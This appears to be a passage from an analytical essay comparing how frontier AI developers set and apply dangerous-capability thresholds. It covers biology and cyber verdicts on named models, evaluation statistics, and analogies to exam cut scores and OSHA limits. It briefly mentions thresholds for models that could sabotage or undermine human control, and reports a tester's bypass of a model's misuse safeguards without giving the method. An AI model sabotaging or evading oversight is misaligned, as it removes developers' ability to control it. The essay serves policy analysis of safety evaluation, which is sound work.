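Anthropic's February 2026 threshold was ambiguous even though it included numbers. It referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the former. The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may not produce twice the progress, for example if they are short of computing power.

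In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again to settle a case it had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but AI tools doubled it, so the overall rate stayed the same even though AI was responsible for half of it. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. A panel that cared most about dependence on AI might have decided the opposite.

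Thresholds for models that could work against their developers also leave room for disagreement about how much evidence to require. Anthropic's threshold applies when it is "plausible" that a heavily used system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind's new Tracked level applies when the company cannot rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI lists related abilities as subjects for research but has not set High or Critical levels for them. Two teams could agree that there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is capable of such sabotage and still disagree about whether that makes it plausible. EFSA and the European Medicines Agency had a similar dispute over immune cells in mice, but they could at least compare the resulting doses.

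## Do developers reach the same verdict on similar models?

Developers have reached different verdicts on models of similar strength, but no published case shows whether this was because their experts disagreed or because their rules, tests and models differed. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made the same decision on biology, adding extra safeguards to their strongest models. They diverged on cyberattacks in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as reaching its High threshold and released it to the public. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it withheld a model of similar strength from general release.

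A crossing verdict is a developer's decision that a particular model has or has not reached a capability threshold. Two teams can reach opposite verdicts because they put the threshold in different places or because they measure the model differently. Suppose a dangerous ability could be scored on a single scale from 0 to 100. If one team's threshold is 40 and the other's is 50, a model that both teams score at 45 has crossed only the first. If both thresholds are 45, but the first team's tests give the model 38 and the second team's give it 52, only the second team will conclude that the model has crossed. Teams that agree on both the threshold and the score can still disagree about what to do when the score is uncertain.

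### Biology verdicts since 2025

These verdicts all concern help with known biological or chemical weapons, where the three leading companies' thresholds are most alike:

| Date | Model | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Might have crossed; stricter safeguards |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not crossed |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not crossed, and below an early-warning level |
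| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hard to be confident; strong safeguards |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |

Anthropic and OpenAI both began with precaution. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might help someone build a weapon, but did not claim to have shown that it could. OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Later accounts can easily omit the distinction between a precaution and a demonstrated capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports only that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'".

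Google DeepMind reached the opposite verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the model beside GPT-5 in a comparison of developers' safety tests. Gemini may have been the weaker model, but Google DeepMind's reason suggests that the company also applied a different rule. It wrote that Gemini "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A model that helped with some stages some of the time would not meet that standard. A team that required safeguards unless it could rule out the danger might have decided that the same model crossed the threshold.

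The 2026 verdicts from OpenAI and Anthropic lead to much the same action. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold, CB-1, and applied filters that check the model's answers as it produces them. It was more definite in judging that the model had not passed CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons, because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing which hypotheses to pursue.

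This agreement is weak evidence that the two companies would set the same threshold. Both treat a model as having crossed their threshold when they are unsure, and their strongest models may now be capable enough that the companies would be unsure with any reasonable threshold.

### When a team cannot be sure

Two developers with the same threshold and the same test results can disagree about many models if one adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability and the other waits until the capability is demonstrated. Suppose 20 of 100 models have the capability. All 20 pass an easy test for it, but so do 30 of the harmless models. Only eight of the 20 pass a much harder test, and no harmless model does. The first developer will treat the 50 models that passed the easy test as crossing the threshold, while the second will treat only the eight that passed the harder test that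 way. They will disagree about 42 models, of which 12 are dangerous and 30 are not.

The choice between these rules depends on how a team weighs a missed danger against an unnecessary restriction. Developers also choose how far to investigate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a common sequence. A developer first compares a new model with older ones it considers safe. If that doesn't settle the matter, the developer tests whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding step is a simulation in which novices attempt a chain of tasks with and without the model. A developer whose model removes the obstacle may go on to the simulation, or it may add precautionary safeguards and stop there, in which case it may never learn whether the model crossed the threshold.

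Anthropic acknowledges that once it has safeguards it considers sufficient, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because its overall assessment of risk no longer depends much on the answer. That is sensible for protecting the public, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about where the company's threshold lies.

A precautionary verdict can also reflect the limits of the tests more than the model's abilities. When every new model gets full marks on an easy test, the developer can no longer use that test to rule anything out. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests. That left Anthropic with trends in performance, which it calls noisy, and the opinions of staff who had used the model, which it calls subjective.

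Google DeepMind has handled uncertainty partly by setting an early-warning level below its threshold. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the threshold. A company with only one threshold would have had to call the model either dangerous or safe.

Companies don't apply the same rule to every threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic applied safeguards to Mythos Preview because it had doubts about the model. For automated AI research, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it was less confident in this verdict than for any earlier model. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It might have reached a different verdict if it had required high confidence that the model was below the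 threshold. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the CB-1 safeguards added less burden, because Anthropic already had filters for biology in place.

OpenAI has changed the rule it applied to a single model. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. By 3 September, when OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model "meets our Critical threshold". A reader comparing OpenAI's verdict on Astra with a rival's verdict on its own model would have been using a doubt in August and a positive finding in September.

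### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

The closest comparison between two companies comes from April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 later that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran both models on the same simulated cyberattack.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. It released the model to the public with safeguards, including automated monitors that block high-risk answers, and reserved some abilities for security professionals whose identity it had checked. In testing before release, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version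 worked.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no threshold in its policy required it to. A footnote in the system card says that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic explained that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave the model to a small number of partners, for defensive security work only. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making that model generally available.

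OpenAI put its model on general release even though it had crossed a threshold, while Anthropic did not, even though its model had crossed none. Thresholds are a poor guide to how dangerous a company thinks a model is if the company can restrict models for other reasons, or release them because it trusts its safeguards.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed similarly on AISI's simulation, though the comparison depends on the results chosen. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model.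 For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card reports 1 success in 10 attempts, and AISI's later post reports 3 in 10.

| Model | Reported by | Completed | Exact 95% interval, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | AISI | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 |

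The intervals show which long-run success rates are compatible with the results of ten attempts. The last interval starts at 26 per cent, for example, because a model with that success rate would complete six or more attempts in only about one of every 40 sets of ten. All four intervals overlap, but the underlying rates could still differ, so a direct test is more informative. For the widest gap in the table, 1 success against 6, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, just short of conventional significance. For 3 against 6 it gives 0.37. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

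Chance could also explain the two different figures for GPT-5.5, and even the rise between the two Mythos checkpoints. However, the newer checkpoint completed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first had never completed it, which suggests that the newer one really was stronger. A verdict on the first checkpoint might therefore not have held for the second, even though both had the same name.

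On AISI's shorter tasks, the ranking depends on the scoring method. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent of expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, more than any other model AISI had tested. It came second on average success rate per attempt, with 66.7 per cent, give or take 15.9 points. The first Mythos checkpoint scored 73 per cent, which is well within that margin.

The evidence for a real gap between the models comes from tests on real software. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.5 partly because the model failed to produce a working attack of critical severity against any of the widely used, well-defended programs in its tests. It found promising flaws but was poor at judging which to pursue. Anthropic says Mythos Preview succeeded at the kind of attack that GPT-5.5 failed to produce. If that is right, a team applying OpenAI's rules to Mythos Preview might have called it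 Critical in April, five months before OpenAI first used that label for one of its own models. But the team might also have decided otherwise, because OpenAI's wording requires flaws of every severity level in many critical systems.

Sceptics of Anthropic's account argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in response. The benchmark results are a fair reason for doubt, but the lack of a catastrophe is a weaker one, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and could have been right both to call it High and to release it.

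Neither company's team gave a verdict on the other's model, so the April cases can't show that the two teams disagreed. The cases involved different models, internal tests, rules and companies. AISI ran the same test on both models, but neither company based its decision on that test alone. The outcomes might have matched if Anthropic had written a cyber threshold, or if OpenAI's team had examined a model that could break into web browsers.

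### Errors that more attempts would not remove

Extra attempts reduce chance error, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing or brings out too little of a model's ability. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so a high score may overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company. AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt. Performance was still improving at the limit, so a low score may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

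The tester's own skill can matter more than either. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collects cases in which changing the procedure changed the score. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the success rate rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind's model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research with one attempt at each task, and about 0.72 when the company recalculated the score to allow several. Anthropic measured one of its older models at 0.21 on a set of research tasks where METR had obtained 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. These cases show that two competent teams could test one model and place it on opposite sides of a threshold, but Stein-Perlman picked them because they were striking, so they don't show how large such errors usually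 are.

The scoring rule can hide large differences too. OpenAI runs each of its simulated attacks 16 times and counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass 56 per cent of the time. By the same standard, all four results in the table above would count as passes. Of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, the later GPT-5.4 passed 11, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. The drop from 12 to 11 comes from one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex passed and GPT-5.4 failed, and may be due to luck.

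### GPT-6 Astra and the missing second opinion

Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's different verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had placed Sol at High, below Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38 per cent), while Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). Chance is very unlikely to produce so large a gap on so many challenges.

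The number of solved challenges still doesn't determine where the threshold should be. A team that set it at 30 would have labeled both models Critical, but at 100 it would have labeled neither. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do without human intervention, so it also matters how much help a model had. *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work, to find two unknown flaws in the Chrome browser that an attacker could have combined to escape its protections. That doesn't show whether the model could have found them alone.

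Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no equivalent verdict to give. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found that neither company had a counterpart to OpenAI's Critical cyber level, and they concluded that the developers could not yet harmonise their thresholds at that level. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shares Mythos Preview with defenders, it predicted that many other companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It did not specify in that forecast where a dangerous level begins or whether Astra has reached one.

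OpenAI's announcement is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI considers Astra more dangerous than its earlier models, but it does little to show whether another company's experts would have put Astra, or a comparable model of their own, in the same category.

### Do the reports explain their verdicts?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies publish test results and a verdict without explaining how the results lead to the verdict. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

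He makes similar objections to the other companies. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That does not establish that Sonnet 4 was safe, because if a company can't rule out danger in its best model, its second-best may be dangerous too.

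One reader of his post partly defended the companies, arguing that they are right to demand very high scores before declaring a model dangerous. The tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can excel at them and still be much less useful in practice. This argument is reasonable for tests made up of short questions, but less so for a simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours. The same reader could not see why Anthropic had judged Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good test. Frontier Model Forum accepts any method that rigorously links the evidence to the conclusion, which allows several answers.

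OpenAI's later reports explain more. The GPT-5.5 card gives specific test failures as reasons for ruling out Critical in cybersecurity. For some biology tests, OpenAI chose in advance the score that would raise concern. It set this at 50 per cent for a test of picking out proteins that bind to a target, reasoning that a project with many steps will probably fail if each step has a low chance of success. A project with five steps would succeed 3 per cent of the time if each step worked half the time, and 59 per cent of the time if each worked nine times in ten. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI still treated it as High in biology. That test can't have led to the verdict, and readers still have to guess which results did.

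The explanations remain uneven even within one document. The AI self-improvement section of the April card gives new results for GPT-5.5, but its verdict is about GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model. OpenAI probably carried the sentence over from the earlier report by mistake. If so, the sentence was general enough to reuse unchanged, so it explained little about how the results led to the verdict.

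Anthropic's Mythos card is the closest thing to a company's reply to Stein-Perlman. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that its verdicts increasingly rely on subjective judgement, and that it found some oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. This makes a second opinion more valuable. Another team can check a test score, but the only way to check a verdict based on staff impressions and a reading of noisy trends is to have other people make the judgement.

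### Outside testers of the same model

Several outside groups have tested GPT-5.5, which at least holds the model constant. OpenAI summarises their findings in its card:

| Tester | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a non-profit | Biology | Above all expert human scores on tests of knowledge |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biology | No broad increase over an earlier GPT-5 model |
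| Irregular | Cyber | Significant help for novices and moderately skilled attackers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyber | Marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex in expert probing |
| AISI | Cyber | May be able to attack small, weakly defended networks alone |

The biology findings are closer than they sound. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with human experts and other leading models, while the American centre compared it with a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse dangerous requests. A model can outperform experts and still add little to what an earlier model could do, so both testers may be right. If each tester had to give a verdict, its choice of baseline could decide the result, as it could with the written thresholds.

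Irregular came closest to confirming OpenAI's verdict on cyberattacks. It concluded that GPT-5.5 may remove some obstacles to large-scale operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold. This gives the verdict some outside support, but Irregular was working with OpenAI, hedged its conclusion with "may", and saw limits on what the model could do in the real world.

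None of the summaries includes a separate verdict on whether GPT-5.5 had crossed a threshold. A more direct test would give two companies' teams the same evidence on an unnamed model and ask each to apply both companies' written thresholds without conferring. If the verdicts changed with the wording of the threshold but not with the team, the companies would mainly disagree about where to set the threshold. If the teams reached different verdicts using the same wording, they would disagree about the evidence or about how much doubt to tolerate. Each team could also record how likely it thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold, to distinguish between those two explanations.

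## How much disagreement can a threshold bear and still be defended?

A threshold can be defended despite wide disagreement if few real cases fall between the rival values, or if mistakes about those cases do little harm. Even then, the institution needs to give reasons for its number. In two disputes over thresholds, American courts upheld a school pass mark and struck down a set of hundreds of workplace exposure limits. Disagreement among experts did not decide either ruling.

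### Is every threshold arbitrary?

In the best-known attack on cut scores, the American education researcher Gene Glass wrote in 1978 that attempts to set them were either "blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises, as Cizek quotes him. His opponents replied that a choice can depend on judgement without being capricious. A country with a voting age of 18 could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but not 5 or 50.

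Defenders of a threshold can use a distinction that Michael Kane, a measurement specialist, drew in 1994 between the performance standard, the level of competence adequate for some purpose, and the passing score, the number that expresses that level on a test. Choosing the level is a matter of policy, but the number can be wrong in a more ordinary way, for example if the judges misread how hard the questions are. Kane also advised institutions to decide what they want a pass mark to achieve, and whether they need one at all, before they choose a method. Cizek's definition compares setting a cut score to due process in law, where a decision is legitimate if officials followed rational rules. On this view, a critic who shows that another number was possible must also find fault with the procedure, the reasons or the consequences.

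Glass was right that a sound procedure does not lead to a single number. The two Malaysian panels followed the same written instructions and finished 16 points apart, and the school could have defended either result as properly reached. Glass's opponents were also right that people can still argue sensibly about which result is better, by checking the judges' predictions and questioning their priorities. But a review of one panel's procedure can't show how much the number depended on the choice of judges.

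Professional rules call for only part of this information. According to Cizek, under the 1985 edition of the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, examiners should publish the method behind a cut score, the reasons for it, the evidence that it is valid and the qualifications of the judges. They should also describe how the rate of wrong classifications changes with the share of candidates who really belong in each category. A secondary provision calls for the standard error of candidates' marks near the cut score. That error reflects how much a candidate's mark might vary from one test to another, so it would exist even if every panel agreed on the pass mark. The 1999 edition does call for an estimate of how much the cut score itself would vary, though a single panel can reveal only part of that variation.

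### A pass mark that survived in court

In 1990, Texas began requiring students to pass a test in reading, mathematics and writing to graduate from high school. The pass mark was 60 per cent in the first year and 70 per cent after that. Officials projected that, with the higher mark, at least 73 per cent of African American students, 67 per cent of Hispanic students and 50 per cent of white students would fail mathematics. Two advocacy groups and nine students who had not passed sued the state, arguing that the test discriminated against minorities.

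Judge Prado (2000), in *GI Forum Image De Tejas v. Texas Educ. Agency*, upheld the state's policies although he found them "debated and debatable among learned people". The state board had considered the 70 per cent pass mark on the previous test, field-test results and advice from committees of educators. It had also discussed how many students might fail, had reason to think the projections were too high, and phased in the new mark. Prado concluded that the pass mark was not arbitrary, but added that a state could not lawfully choose just any number.

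The state's reasons supported a pass mark near 70 per cent, but gave no grounds for choosing 70 over 65. A year earlier, Texas had passed students who scored 60. Prado would probably have upheld any of these figures, because he had to defer to the state on education and the law required only a clear relationship between the pass mark and a legitimate goal. Haney, who had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs, still calls the passing scores "arbitrary and discriminatory" in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. Schafer (2000), in *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency*, concluded from the ruling that states should have an educational justification for how they set a cut score. A state could have such a justification without knowing whether a second group of educators would choose the same score.

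Texas also gave students at least eight attempts before their scheduled graduation. Prado noted that this made a competent student less likely to fail for good and a weak one more likely to pass. If the attempts were independent, a student with a 30 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 94 per cent chance of passing at least once in eight. The number of attempts could therefore matter more to a borderline student than a few points on the pass mark.

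### Workplace limits that did not survive

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued limits for 428 airborne substances in a single rule in 1989. It lowered 212 existing limits, set 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. Industry groups challenged the rule, and so did the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, which thought the limits protected workers too little. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*.

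The court accepted that it had to uphold an agency's choice between two fairly conflicting views, even if the judges would have chosen differently. OSHA lost because it had not shown how it got from the evidence to its numbers. For most substances, it described a few studies and announced a limit without estimating how much risk workers faced. It cited no study for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. Many limits were far below the levels at which studies had found harm. The court assumed that OSHA had applied safety factors (also called uncertainty factors), but OSHA had not explained how it chose them.

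OSHA argued that its limits fell within a "zone of reasonableness". The court answered that it could not tell where that zone was without an estimate or explanation of the risk. An institution that defends its threshold as one of several reasonable values therefore has to explain what makes a value reasonable.

The dispute over perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, shows how disagreement about a limit differs from a lack of reasons for it. OSHA set the limit at 25 parts per million. The union thought employers could perhaps achieve 10, while industry said that even 25 was not feasible. OSHA compared the cost to dry cleaners with the sales and profits of the whole personal-services sector, which includes barbers and funeral homes. It did not examine the cost to industrial degreasing firms, the other main users. The court said it could not tell from this record which side was right.

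Better explanations might not have saved every limit. OSHA estimated that its new limits would still allow 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed workers for carbon tetrachloride and 40 for vinyl bromide, and it called both risks significant. The law required the most protective feasible limit, and OSHA had not claimed that stricter limits were infeasible.

The court delayed its order at OSHA's request while the government considered an appeal, according to OSHA (1993). From 22 March 1993, OSHA enforced only the rule's "transitional" limits and two other tables, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. Workers lost the new limits, including many that nobody had seriously disputed. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme, and that the court should have left the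 unchallenged limits in force.

One court required OSHA to have substantial evidence for each limit, while the other showed Texas the deference that judges give states on education. Neither court asked whether a second group of experts would have reached the same numbers, so their rulings give little guidance on how reliable a threshold has to be.

### How many cases fall in the disputed range?

Two thresholds can be far apart without changing any decision. In the Birmingham study, every student would still have passed with any lower cut score. For bisphenol A, the choice of threshold does matter, because some adults' estimated intakes lie between EFSA's limit and BfR's. BfR expects that intakes have fallen since EFSA made those estimates. If so, even more people are between the two limits, because an intake that drops just below BfR's limit is still far above EFSA's.

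A small disagreement between panels can matter if an important case falls between their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write biological protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 2 in advance. A panel that had chosen 1.9 would have reached the opposite conclusion about Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so chance could also have moved Opus 4.5's score across the threshold.

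The severity of each kind of mistake matters as well as the number of disputed cases. Suppose 100 cases fall in the disputed range, 30 of them are dangerous, and missing a dangerous case is ten times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If restricting a harmless case counts as one unit of harm, the stricter threshold does 70 units of harm by restricting 70 harmless cases, and the looser one does 300 by missing 30 dangerous ones. Choosing the looser panel's threshold would therefore do 230 more units of harm. With the same ten-to-one weighting, the stricter threshold is better whenever more than one in eleven of the disputed cases is dangerous, so the institution can often decide without knowing the exact share.

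Experts alone should not decide how to weigh the two errors. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) similarly argues that AI developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public debate and input from many groups.

### How long would a gap last?

Models keep improving, so a model line that passes the stricter of two thresholds will probably pass the looser one later. The gap between the thresholds can then be expressed as a delay. If a measured capability doubles every d months, the delay is

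delay in months = d × log₂(higher threshold / lower threshold)

The table is only an illustration. It assumes that the capability grows at a steady rate and compares doubling times of four and eight months.

| Gap between thresholds | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.3 months | 4.7 months |
| Twofold | 4 months | 8 months |
| Fivefold | 9.3 months | 18.6 months |
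| Tenfold | 13.3 months | 26.6 months |

If capability doubles at a steady rate, it takes only about three times as long to cross a tenfold gap between thresholds as a twofold gap, not five times. If a developer released a new model every three months and capability doubled every four months, one or two models would fall inside a twofold gap and four or five inside a tenfold gap.

Whether four months matters depends on how long safeguards take to build. If they take six months, a developer that starts when its model reaches the stricter threshold will need two more months when a successor reaches the looser one, while a developer that waits for the looser threshold will need all six. The developer could therefore begin work at the stricter threshold even if it believes the looser one is correct.

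This conversion needs a scale on which ratios mean something, such as the length of a task that a model can complete. It doesn't work for a difference between "significant" and "meaningful" help. It also doesn't apply to most chemical limits, because exposure to a chemical such as bisphenol A doesn't double every few months, and a gap between two safe doses can last for decades.

### Two panels, a published range or the cautious end

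The simplest remedy is to divide the available experts into two panels. In the invented example of an examining board, splitting ten judges into two panels of five cut the full standard error from 3.5 to 2.8 points. It also lets the board see a disagreement that one panel of ten would have hidden. However, each panel has fewer specialties and gives a persuasive member more influence. The board should decide beforehand what it will do if the panels disagree. Otherwise, it can choose between averaging the results and convening a third panel based on whether it likes the average.

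When two panels differ, publishing a range is more honest than publishing one number, but it works best if cases inside the range get their own response. Medical panels can label a case uncertain and leave it to the doctor. An examining board could give borderline candidates a second test, and an AI developer could restrict a model to selected users while outside experts examine it. Without an intermediate response, a range mostly lets a company quote the upper end and its critics quote the lower.

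An institution could instead adopt the stricter panel's threshold. This makes sense if missed dangers are much worse than needless restrictions, but the result depends on how many panels the institution asks. If panels' thresholds are normally distributed, the strictest of two is on average about half a standard deviation stricter than the typical panel's, and the strictest of ten about one and a half. An institution could therefore make its threshold stricter just by asking more panels, even if no expert changed their mind.

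It also isn't always obvious which end of the range is the cautious one. A high pass mark protects patients but fails more competent students, and a strict limit on a model that finds software flaws may keep it from defenders as well as attackers. Experts may also build caution into their estimates before the institution adds more. It would be clearer to ask each panel for its best estimate and let the institution add a safety margin openly. American courts have allowed cautious assumptions with respectable scientific support, but the court in the OSHA case would not accept a margin that the agency couldn't explain.

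### A common minimum for AI developers

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues address disagreement between companies. They call for a minimum threshold that all developers would share and a common way of measuring it, though any company could adopt a stricter one. They argue that when thresholds differ and outsiders can't check them, a company with weak rules puts pressure on the others to match it.

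The frameworks give some support to this argument. The Frontier Model Forum reported that, as of June 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had provisions that could make their safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI could relax a requirement if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection, but only after confirming that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Under rules like these, a lenient company can affect how strict the others are.

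For cyberattacks, the lowest proposed threshold uses The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A model would need extra safeguards once it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix in advance the number of attempts, the software around the model and the amount of text it could process. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack at least once, so OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to add safeguards in April 2026. Under the companies' own rules, only OpenAI's model had crossed a threshold.

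Anterola and colleagues' rule for crossing the threshold requires only one success, even though they use a confidence interval so that the result will not depend on "a single noisy draw". Under the rule, the threshold is crossed when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, is above zero. The lower end is zero when there are no successes and above zero when there is at least one. For one success in ten attempts, it is 0.25 per cent.

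One genuine success proves that a model can complete the attack, and Anterola and colleagues could reasonably argue that this is all their threshold requires. But whether a weak model succeeds at least once in ten attempts is largely a matter of luck. If its true success rate is 5 per cent, it has a 40 per cent chance of doing so. Two teams that each made ten attempts with the same model would reach opposite verdicts 48 per cent of the time, even though they agreed on the threshold and the test. A single false success, caused by a fault in the simulation for example, would also meet the threshold.

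The rule would offer real protection if the lower end of the interval had to exceed a positive rate, such as 5 per cent. That would take three successes in ten attempts or six in 40. The table gives the chance that a model would cross the threshold under each version:

| True success rate, per cent | At least 1 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 | At least 6 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
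| 5 | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% | 21% |
| 30 | 97% | 62% | 99% |

Requiring three successes in ten attempts would avoid most false alarms but miss 38 per cent of models that succeed 30 per cent of the time. Forty attempts would solve most of that problem but require four times as much testing.

Anterola and colleagues preferred a threshold of zero because any positive rate would need defending. They point out that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success marked a real change. Their rule still implies a rate, which depends on the number of attempts. A model has an even chance of crossing the threshold if its true success rate is 6.7 per cent with ten attempts, or 0.7 per cent with 100. The change may also have been less sudden than they suggest. They put Claude Opus 4.6 below 5 per cent after it failed all ten attempts, but a 95 per cent interval for that result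 extends to 31 per cent.

### The lowest common denominator

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues derive a common minimum from the companies' own wording. Anthropic's threshold is twice the baseline rate of progress, and OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months. The two add the same amount of progress if Anthropic's is measured over a year, "several months" means three, and both baselines are the same. A year at double speed adds a year of progress beyond the baseline, and so do three months at five times the speed. Anterola and colleagues choose OpenAI's version as the common minimum because a model needs more advanced abilities to reach it.

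Equal extra progress doesn't make the thresholds interchangeable. A company that progressed at three times the baseline rate for two years would gain four extra years of progress without reaching the common minimum, though it could have crossed Anthropic's threshold in the first year.

They test the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using a combined index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. A year of progress at that rate would have satisfied the speed part of Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic also asks whether AI plausibly caused the acceleration. The common minimum has no requirement about cause. The result is also sensitive to the choice of baseline,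 because two models are too few to establish a trend with much confidence.

A minimum that every company must be able to accept has the opposite problem from the strictest panel's threshold, because adding a more lenient company can only make it looser. It can rule out extreme carelessness, but it isn't a good estimate of where danger begins.

Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet set a minimum for biological weapons. No existing test covers the whole path from idea to attack while also being hard enough for current models and open to independent checking. A common minimum for cyberattacks cannot yet be enforced. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a shared threshold.

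### What if the shared threshold is wrong?

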